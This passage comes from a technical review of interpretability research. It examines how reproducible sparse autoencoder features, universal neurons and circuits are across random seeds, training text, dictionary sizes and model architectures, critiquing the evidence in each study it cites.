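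The plane features are thus much harder to reproduce, but rotation within the plane can't be the whole reason. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a direction in the plane matches anything within 46 degrees on either side, or about a quarter of the full circle. If another run placed 20 directions at random in the same plane, the chance that all of them would miss is

(1 − 0.253)²⁰ ≈ 0.003.

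Nearly every plane feature should therefore have a match. One would expect a value of 0.25 if the other run had only a single direction in the plane.

Two other explanations fit better. The dictionary may not need 20 features for the plane, because three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can produce any point in it with positive coefficients. The remaining features could then represent something else, which could differ from run to run. Alternatively, the learned features may mix a direction in the plane with unrelated directions outside it. Two features that agree perfectly within the plane have a cosine below 0.7 if each tilts more than 33 degrees out of it, in perpendicular directions. The paper's measurements show that the learned features for the plane share a subspace across seeds more than random ones would, which is compatible with either explanation.

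Rotation is a more plausible cause of failed matches in the real dictionaries. Two random directions in a subspace of several hundred dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, so rotating the axes there would make most matches fail. The experiment with the plane supports the general claim that crowded, low-dimensional features are unstable, but it is a poor model of how they become unstable.

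The paper presents this explanation as a concrete mechanism that can cause seed dependence, but says it has not proved that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. How many features count as stable or unstable, and which ones, depends on the two thresholds, although the main trends persist under reasonable changes to them.

### Concepts as curved surfaces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account, in which many concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, and a single direction cannot represent them. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for years, temperatures and colours form other smooth shapes. Moving an activation along the curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" smoothly changes the model's output, so the shape appears to matter to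 the computation.

A dictionary can represent such a curve in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues use "capture" for the case where a few features span the space containing the curve and are active together everywhere on it. In "tiling", each feature covers one stretch. They found that dictionaries of five types mostly fell between the two, in a regime they call "dilution", where many partly redundant features cover overlapping stretches. On the curve for calendar years, some features respond to the last digit, so they are active once every ten years, while others respond to the decade.

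Two runs can divide the same curve at different points and reconstruct it equally well, which would make their features unstable. The paper offers this as an explanation for earlier findings, but its main experiments do not compare dictionaries trained from different seeds. The matching threshold also limits the explanation. If four evenly spaced directions cover a flat loop, every point on the loop is within 45 degrees of one of them, so two runs with shifted directions would still match at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Concepts that need more dimensions, or features that mix several concepts, would be more likely to fail to match.

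If the account is right, a group of features that tile one concept could return even when its members do not. Bhalla and colleagues look for such groups with an Ising model, a model from physics for systems of interacting on–off units. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where hᵢ reflects how often the feature is active and Jᵢⱼ how strongly two features affect each other. Features that span a concept together have positive couplings J. Features that tile it exclude one another, so their couplings are negative, and a strong coupling of either sign suggests that two features belong together.

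In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, these couplings separated the concepts clearly, while the cosines between decoder vectors did not. One could test whether the groups are more stable than their features by applying the method to dictionaries from two seeds and comparing the curves the groups reconstruct.

### Pooling features across runs

The most direct remedy is to keep the features that many runs have found. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, leaving out any that had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to a feature already in the pool. They initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 features that had the highest reappearance probability, then trained it for about two million tokens.

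The new dictionary had far fewer unstable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the average score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests of targeted interventions fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. The main drawback is that several full dictionaries must be trained first, though a modest number removed most of the instability.

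Part of the gain follows from the method itself, which selects features by the same measure later used to evaluate them. Building two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and comparing them would be a more independent test. The short final training lowered the reappearance probability of some features, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

The authors also changed the reconstruction loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This reduced instability but substantially lowered explained variance.

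### Constraining or ordering the features

Another approach limits the solutions that training can reach. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this for image models by requiring each feature to be a weighted average of data points. For ordinary TopK dictionaries trained on the image model DINOv2, they found that matched features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They interpreted this as half of the concepts returning and half being new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had turned by 60 degrees.

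Fel and colleagues report that their constraint makes dictionaries about as stable as older, non-neural methods do, and that a relaxed version reconstructs as well as standard SAEs. Shared starting weights may account for much of the agreement. The method has not yet shown a benefit for language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get it to reconstruct competitively on text.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, gave the features a fixed order. Their loss is

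Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²,

where x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction from only the first ℓ features in the dictionary and p(ℓ) is the weight of that term. The first feature contributes to every term and the last to only one, so training should put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do this with a few nested groups instead of every position.

On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordering raised the average matched cosine between seeds from 0.572 to 0.664. The average cosine with the true features rose much more, from 0.479 to 0.814. If two runs each have a cosine of 0.814 with the true features and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other should be about 0.814², or 0.66, almost exactly the observed 0.664. The same calculation gives 0.23 for ordinary dictionaries, far below the observed 0.572. Those runs agreed with each other more than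 with the true features, so much of their agreement was probably on wrong directions.

On Gemma-2 2B, the ordered dictionaries of 4,096 features were more stable than Matryoshka SAEs near the start of the list, but their advantage over the better Matryoshka variant disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Their average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. Their reconstructions were also slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. Training takes more computation because the loss covers many prefixes, and imposing the wrong order could suppress equally valid features.

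### Combining whole dictionaries

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) kept all the features from several runs. In naive bagging, they trained eight dictionaries from different starting weights and averaged the reconstructions, which is equivalent to joining the dictionaries into one. In boosting, they trained each new dictionary to reconstruct what the previous ones had missed. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

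| Dictionary | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.920 | 0.581 |
| Single, with as many features as the ensemble | 0.948 | 0.268 |
| Naive bagging, eight dictionaries | 0.974 | 0.633 |
| Boosting, eight dictionaries | 0.995 | 0.583 |

Both ensembles were much more stable than one large dictionary, but only bagging was more stable than one of ordinary size. The stability score averages each feature's highest cosine with any feature in the other four runs. That search covers four dictionaries if each run trains a single dictionary, and 32 if each run trains an ensemble of eight. The members of a bagged ensemble are ordinary dictionaries, so the whole gain from bagging comes from the larger search and does not mean that its features are easier to reproduce.

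Bagging also leaves near-copies of the same feature in the ensemble, which weakens ablations. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues removed the 20 features most related to gender, to stop a classifier from using gender to distinguish professors from nurses. The score was 0.039 for a single dictionary, 0.021 for bagging and 0.066 for boosting, where higher is better. They suspect bagging did worst because copies of the removed features remained. Boosting avoids most of this duplication, but its dictionaries have to train one after another.

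### Consistency across samples

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a different kind of consistency, in which one feature represents a concept wherever it occurs in the text. Ordinary training can split a concept among several features. It can also produce features that miss some instances of their concept, as when a feature for words starting with "S" is inactive on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead.

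Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss. For each feature i, let j be the feature whose decoder vector is most similar, with cosine ρ (counted as zero if negative). The penalty is the average over features of

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖),

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the feature's squared activations over a batch of tokens. Suppose a concept occurs at two tokens, with strengths 3 and 4. If one feature represents both, its norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If two features represent one token each, the norms add up to 7. The L1 penalty is 7 in both cases, so it gives no reason to keep the concept together. The factor ρ² largely exempts features that point in unrelated directions.

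On Gemma-2 2B, this method reduced both splitting and gaps more than any other method that preserved reconstruction quality. It added little computation, but doubling the penalty's strength began to harm reconstruction. Jin and colleagues warn that the method may suppress legitimate features that point in similar directions.

Reducing the number of ways to split a concept might also make dictionaries agree more across seeds, but the reported metrics do not measure this. The authors trained five dictionaries with different seeds and found little variation in two scores, one for gaps and one for how closely each feature resembles its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. Dictionaries with different features can still have similar scores, so the next step would be to match features across the five dictionaries.

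## Dictionaries trained on other text or at another size

Changing an SAE's training text or dictionary size can alter the features it learns more than changing the seed does. Some of that change is expected, since new text brings new concepts and a larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions. These expected changes are hard to distinguish from cases where a feature simply fails to reappear.

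### Changing the text

In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, a researcher trained 73 SAEs to compare several of these choices. The baseline was a TopK dictionary at layer 8 with 12,288 features and k = 16, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A feature counted as matched if its cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary was above a threshold.

| What differed | Features matched |
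|---|---|
| Training text | 6% to 29% |
| Number of active features | 33% to 56% |
| Type of SAE | 43% to 60% |
| Seed | 55% to 56% |

The 6% is the agreement between dictionaries trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and on RedPajama, a broad text collection. Agreement was 29% between dictionaries trained on two broad collections, RedPajama and the Pile. The dictionaries in each pair appear to have shared a seed, and therefore their starting weights, which normally raises agreement, so text may matter even more than the table suggests. The pairs that differed in type or sparsity seem to have had the same advantage, so the effects of type and sparsity can't be ranked fairly against the effect of the seed.

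The dictionaries also kept changing during training. Only about 70% of features matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens, although the loss barely changed. Yet dictionaries worked reasonably well at reconstructing activations from text collections they weren't trained on, which suggests that different sets of features can represent much the same information.

Even the order of the training text affects which features a dictionary learns. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order. The share of features with a neighbour in the other run above a cosine of 0.9, a strict threshold, fell to 30% during training. Between runs with different starting weights, the share rose to 20% after about 200 million activations. A fair test of a new text would therefore include a control run on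 the old text in a new order.

Overlap was higher in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained SAEs on five collections of text and found that pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, mostly gave no overlap and never gave more than 15%. Overlap between the SAEs may be higher here because a vector for a whole text mainly reflects its topic, whereas many of the unstable features in GPT-2 respond to spelling.

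### How much text a dictionary needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "shared" means that both cosines also exceed 0.7.

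| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million activations, long before the features matched. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's features have settled.

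Many partners may match because both runs started from the same weights, so the high rates of "same partner" are less reassuring. In two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. One of these pairs has an average cosine below 0.2 and two quite different descriptions. The comparison also lacks a second 500-million run with a new seed, which would show how much agreement is possible.

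The choice of activations matters as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as far apart as possible, which favoured unusually large ones. The resulting features were easier to describe than those from random selection in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse.

### Text written by the model itself

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suggest that dictionaries are unstable partly because they are trained on text unlike anything the model has learned to handle. On this view, such text produces activations that don't reflect the model's normal processing, and the SAE learns spurious features from them. To avoid this, they had each model generate the text for training its dictionaries, usually about 100 million tokens in total, giving it only the token that marks the start of a text. They then trained two TopK dictionaries with different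 seeds and counted the features whose matched decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The first comparison was with datasets of instructions and answers, which should be unlike the Pythia models' training data because the models were never trained to follow instructions.

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
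| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text has a clear advantage in the larger model, but in the smaller one its advantage over Alpaca and Open-Instruct is less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to be meaningful with one pair of seeds. Text generated by the other Pythia model also gave lower agreement than a model's own text, at 22.9% for the 2.8B model and 68.9% for the 1.4B model. This supports the proposed explanation, since the two models learned from the same data.

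Familiarity can't be the only factor, because a model's own text should be the most familiar to it, yet web text usually gave higher agreement. The Pile gave higher agreement than generated text in GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models, and FineWeb, a collection of web pages, did so in all but GPT-2. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models can do, while their generated text began with too narrow a range of first words. A lack of variety could also partly explain why the instruction collections did poorly, since they tend to repeat a few formats.

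Agreement varied far more between models than between texts, from over 50% in GPT-2 to about 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries for the largest models had more active features and lower learning rates, so they may just have needed longer training. Each figure compares two seeds on the same text, so the figures don't measure whether the model's own text and web text produce the same features.

The authors also counted "fake" features, defined as those active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Training on generated text reduced the share of fake features in five of seven models. The two exceptions were Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile itself.

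### Specialised text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) deliberately specialized their dictionaries by training SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope, Google's public set of general-purpose SAEs, which is unsurprising if the test text was also medical. The medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the Gemma Scope features active on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

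O'Neill and colleagues matched the two sets of features but do not report what share had a counterpart. Many of the medical features could be finer versions of general ones, too specific to fit in a dictionary trained on all kinds of text. O'Neill and colleagues also cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on chat data contained features for refusing a request, while those trained on general text did not. A missing refusal feature may therefore reflect the dictionary's training text and not the model.

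SAEs can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small artificial example with three concepts. The training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs failed on the missing pair, even when the researchers supplied the true concept values during training. Sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input, recovered all three concepts. An encoder can therefore depend on its training text in ways that comparing decoder vectors would not reveal.

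### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, several narrow features may replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The narrow features together cover what the broad one did, so splitting need not be a problem.

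Absorption stops a broad feature from activating on some of the words it should cover, as with the earlier "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this case in Gemma 2 2B to the feature specific to "short", whose decoder vector includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that part of the vector, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

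Sparsity explains why training produces absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate features reconstruct the word with an activation of 1 each, for a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along their sum reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed one of them when another occurred only alongside it. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, absorption was more common in the wider and sparser ones.

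Absorption affects which features a group contains. A spelling group could contain "starts with S" in one dictionary and "short" in another for the same prompt, even though the model did the same thing both times.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones or also add new information. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, it supplies information that the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates something already there, so they use it to replace its counterparts in the small dictionary instead.

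Testing every combination would take too long, so features were sorted by their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary. Adding a feature with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the smaller dictionary's error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below 0.7 and counted as novel. One responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the 768-feature dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so new information accounts for roughly half of its advantage.

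For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the cosine cutoff was 0.4 instead of 0.7. Features with cosines between these values mostly duplicated information that the smaller dictionary already had. Ghosh and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.7 on the same layer of the same model, so some features they counted as unshared may have had working equivalents.

### Features made of other features

Some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that the larger dictionaries combined features instead of splitting them. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each coloured shape, so only one needs to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even though its "blue square" feature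 only combines "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a "meta-SAE" on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each vector from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-features. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E", among others. A language model given only descriptions of the meta-features picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time.

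The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions, so the decoder vectors do share structure. The other 45% is unexplained, so the features may not be entirely combinations of meta-features. The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine the features of small ones.

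Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about finding a single set of basic features. In their model, every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M. They prove that if these features combine freely enough, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K. The coloured shapes don't meet this condition. A single "blue square" feature can reproduce both blue and square only if their strengths stay in the same proportion rather than varying independently. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely concepts combine in real text.

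The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common features and add rarer ones. In the embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at still larger sizes. This is good evidence that many features persist when dictionary size changes, but Peng and colleagues did not test the layers inside a text-generating model, where most of the instability has appeared.

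### A finer grain or a failure to reproduce

If a broad feature splits cleanly into narrow ones, combining them recovers it, much as merging nested modules of neurons recovers the larger module. A feature is missing from the new dictionary if no small set of features there can replace it. Matching features one to one can fail to distinguish a split feature from a missing one.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) calculate how similar a broad feature is to each of the narrower features it splits into, in the ideal case. Their similarity measure is 1 if two features' activations are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active together. If a narrow feature takes over a share s of the broad feature's total squared activation, their similarity is √s. With three equal parts, as might happen with base64, each has a similarity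 of √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, so all three would fail a threshold of 0.7 although nothing has been lost. Combining features causes the same problem for decoder vectors. A feature made of four equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of only 0.5 with each.

Their alternative lets a feature have several partners. Each feature starts with an amount equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method finds a cheap way to move all of it to the features of the other dictionary, where a move costs less if the two features are active together. If Pⱼₖ is the amount moved from feature j to feature k, and aⱼ is the amount that j started with, the fraction is

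Tⱼₖ = Pⱼₖ/aⱼ.

After an ideal split, the broad feature's whole amount goes to the narrow features. After absorption, most of it goes to the broad feature's counterpart, and the absorbed fraction goes to the specific feature. If a feature has no counterpart, its amount must still go somewhere, so it goes to features that match it poorly. Suvorikova and colleagues derive these patterns for a few features in isolation. The fractions are harder to interpret in a full dictionary, where thousands of features share the same possible partners.

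Changing a dictionary's size also changes its starting weights, so every comparison between sizes includes a change of seed. A comparison at equal size shows how much the seed contributes. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a match above 0.7 between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, compared with 57% when matching from a dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768. Most of the unmatched features in the second comparison are therefore probably due to the change of size. In a dictionary type where half the features change with the seed, the same 57% would be much harder to interpret.

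Two large dictionaries can both refine a small one even though their narrower features don't match each other. For example, one might split a feature for words starting with "L" into upper and lower case, while the other splits it into English and foreign words. Training several seeds at each size would reveal whether a split is arbitrary, because a split that reflects distinctions in the model should recur across seeds, while an arbitrary one should vary. With only one dictionary at each size, a researcher can't tell which kind of split it is.

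## Neurons and features that recur in retrained models

The instability described so far arises within a single language model. Retraining the model with a new seed produces a different network, which may behave almost identically but distribute functions differently among its components. Researchers have compared the neurons, features and, more recently, circuits of retrained models.

### Matching neurons by their activity

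Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 medium models trained with different random seeds, each with 98,304 MLP neurons. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens of the Pile. They then computed the correlation between each neuron's activations in one model and those of every neuron in the other four. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations always rise and fall together in proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

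With so many candidates, the best correlation will be above zero even for a neuron with no real counterpart. To estimate how far above, the researchers replaced each layer of the other model with random mixtures of its neurons. The mixtures contain nearly the same information as the neurons, but none of them is a neuron. The excess correlation of a neuron is the average, over the four other models, of

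(best correlation with a neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture).

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 medium met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small, so size cannot be the whole reason. The models in each comparison had the same architecture and training data, which should favour agreement.

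A neuron whose best correlation is 0.7 with a neuron and 0.3 with a mixture has an excess of only 0.4, so it fails this test despite having a recognisable counterpart. The authors say that no threshold is principled. For universal neurons, the best correlation in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one, so neurons that recurred in one retrained model tended to recur in all four.

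### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each respond to one specific thing. Many belong to a few families. Neurons in the most common family each respond to a single word or part of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to words that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the token after a comma, to position in the text, to grammatical forms such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

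The families often contain near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some duplicates work as an ensemble, in which each neuron computes the same thing with a somewhat different error, similar to the redundant voting in the "an" community. A retrained model could therefore have the same family with a different number of neurons, and a Jaccard index would count that difference as instability.

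To find out how neurons affect the output, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. Some neurons in later layers raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Others lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Neurons that promote tokens become more common from about halfway through the model, and neurons that suppress them become much more common in the last layers. This pattern was nearly identical in all five seeds. It includes all neurons, universal or not, so the distribution of these roles across layers may recur more widely than individual neurons do.

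One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. It acts through layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. When the neuron is very active, the spread grows, every logit shrinks towards the average, and the next-token probabilities become more even. Forcing the neuron to higher values confirmed this. GPT-2 small has a similar, stronger mechanism. These interventions covered only one model of each size, so they are good evidence for the role but not for its recurrence across seeds.

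### Universal neurons during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. At the last checkpoint it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so universal neurons are not a sharply separate class. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.2%, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models instead of to an average over four pairs.

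More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share exceeded 90% in the last two layers and was lower in the middle of the network. A neuron counts as persistent if it is above the threshold at both checkpoints, even if its best match in the other model has changed. Correlating each neuron with itself at the earlier checkpoint would test more directly whether its role stayed the same.

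Nandan and colleagues also set all the universal neurons to zero, which substantially changed the model's predictions. The effect was largest in the first layer, where many neurons respond to single words and every later layer receives their output. The paper reports that removing "all non-universal neurons" had minimal effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small's predictions would barely change without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which seems very unlikely. The researchers may have removed only a sample of the non-universal neurons, but the paper does not give the sample's size. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, so a fair control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similar weights from the same layers.

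### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for matching features in two different models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Instead of attention heads, Mamba has a running state in each layer that it updates at every token. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, and recorded every feature's activation on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba. They repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from a new seed, and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia.

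| What differed | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs only | 0.81 |
| SAEs and model seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs, training run and architecture | 0.74 |

This design gives an estimate of each change's effect. Retraining only the SAEs lowers the average to 0.81, consistent with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found between dictionary seeds. A new model seed lowers it by a further 0.05, and a new architecture by 0.02. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger, because the search covered twice as many features in Mamba as in Pythia.

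More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Most of these matches were features that respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a particular suffix. Both models receive the same tokens, so such features could match even if the models processed the tokens differently afterwards. Repeating the comparison with an untrained model would show how much of the average correlation depends on token identity. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In many of these pairs, both features responded to the same theme but activated most strongly on different examples.

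The close matches for simple features seem to conflict with what Gerasimov and colleagues found, which is that unstable features often respond to spelling. Both results can hold if spelling features reappear in a different layer, because Wang and colleagues searched all layers, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries at a single layer. The two papers also measure similarity differently, and two features can be active on the same tokens even if their decoder vectors point in different directions.

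Matched features usually appeared at a similar relative depth in Pythia and Mamba. For example, a feature from layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers would most often match one near layer 6 of Mamba's 24. This suggests the two models build their features in a similar order.

### Do whole circuits return?

Wang and colleagues also compared induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the model predicts "B". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head uses this information to find B and copy it. Path patching, which changes the signal along selected connections, showed that Mamba combines A and B in the running state of layer 17, one token after B, and later retrieves them from there. The two models therefore use a similar procedure with components that cannot be matched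 one to one. Wang and colleagues compared the circuits by hand and did not measure their similarity.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many attention heads are needed to carry the answer in the name task. They studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed. They replaced the activations of a set of heads with those from a second prompt and counted how often the answer changed to match the second prompt. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that changes the answer in this way more often than a chosen threshold. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

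All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five needed two each. In each of those five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of its 144 heads was enough. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three.

The agreement on two heads is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the heads do the same thing in each model. The disagreement at 0.95 is also less serious than it sounds, because a small difference in performance can change the circuit size. If the best pair of heads succeeds 96% of the time in one model and 94% in another, the circuit sizes are two and three, although the pairs are almost equally effective. In one language model, the size at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, so the difference between seeds is no larger than the change within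 a single run.

The same paper gives clearer evidence that circuit sizes differ in small recurrent networks. Thirty networks learned to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, all with perfect accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

Behaviour can recur much more reliably than components. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training at which models tend to choose the wrong name in a sentence with a repeated name. All nine Pythia-160M runs, which differed in seed, data order or initial weights, showed this behaviour, with an average accuracy of 27.7%. Replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name shifted all nine models towards the correct answer. The runs therefore all depend on the repetition, but this experiment does not test whether they use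 similar components to detect or respond to it.

### Different neurons in a shared space

Two models can represent exactly the same information without having a single pair of matching neurons. Suppose two neurons in model A have independent activations a and b with equal variance, and two neurons in model B have the activations

(a + b)/√2  and  (a − b)/√2.

B's activations are a rotation of A's, so they preserve all distances and angles between inputs, and a and b can be recovered from them exactly. But each neuron in B correlates with each neuron in A at only 0.71 in absolute value, and this would fall to 0.25 if B instead mixed sixteen independent signals evenly. A search for matching neurons would therefore find almost nothing, even though a comparison of the whole spaces would show perfect agreement.

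*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) ranks several such comparisons by strictness. Two models can agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours without agreeing on all the distances between inputs, so matching distances is the stricter test. Even the strictest test in the paper depends only on distances, which rotation doesn't change, so two models could pass it with no matching neurons.

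Models trained from different seeds may differ by a rotation of the residual stream, because later weights can compensate for it. A rotation is less plausible within an MLP layer, because the model applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the result. This may be why some MLP neurons match across seeds at all.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this idea on nine Pythia-70M models with different seeds. It applied an SAE trained on one model's residual stream to each of the other models, first directly and then after a rotation that aligned the two models' activations as closely as possible. The ranges in the table cover seven positions in the network.

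| Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of a feature's activity in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. The explained variance supports this less strongly than it appears to. In McCann's control on a much smaller model, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance at most positions even when its input was random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction after rotation could therefore mean only that the two models' activations have similar means and covariances. The correlations are a better test of the features themselves. They rise well above their starting values but stay far from 1, so rotation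 explains part of the difference between seeds but leaves much of it unexplained.

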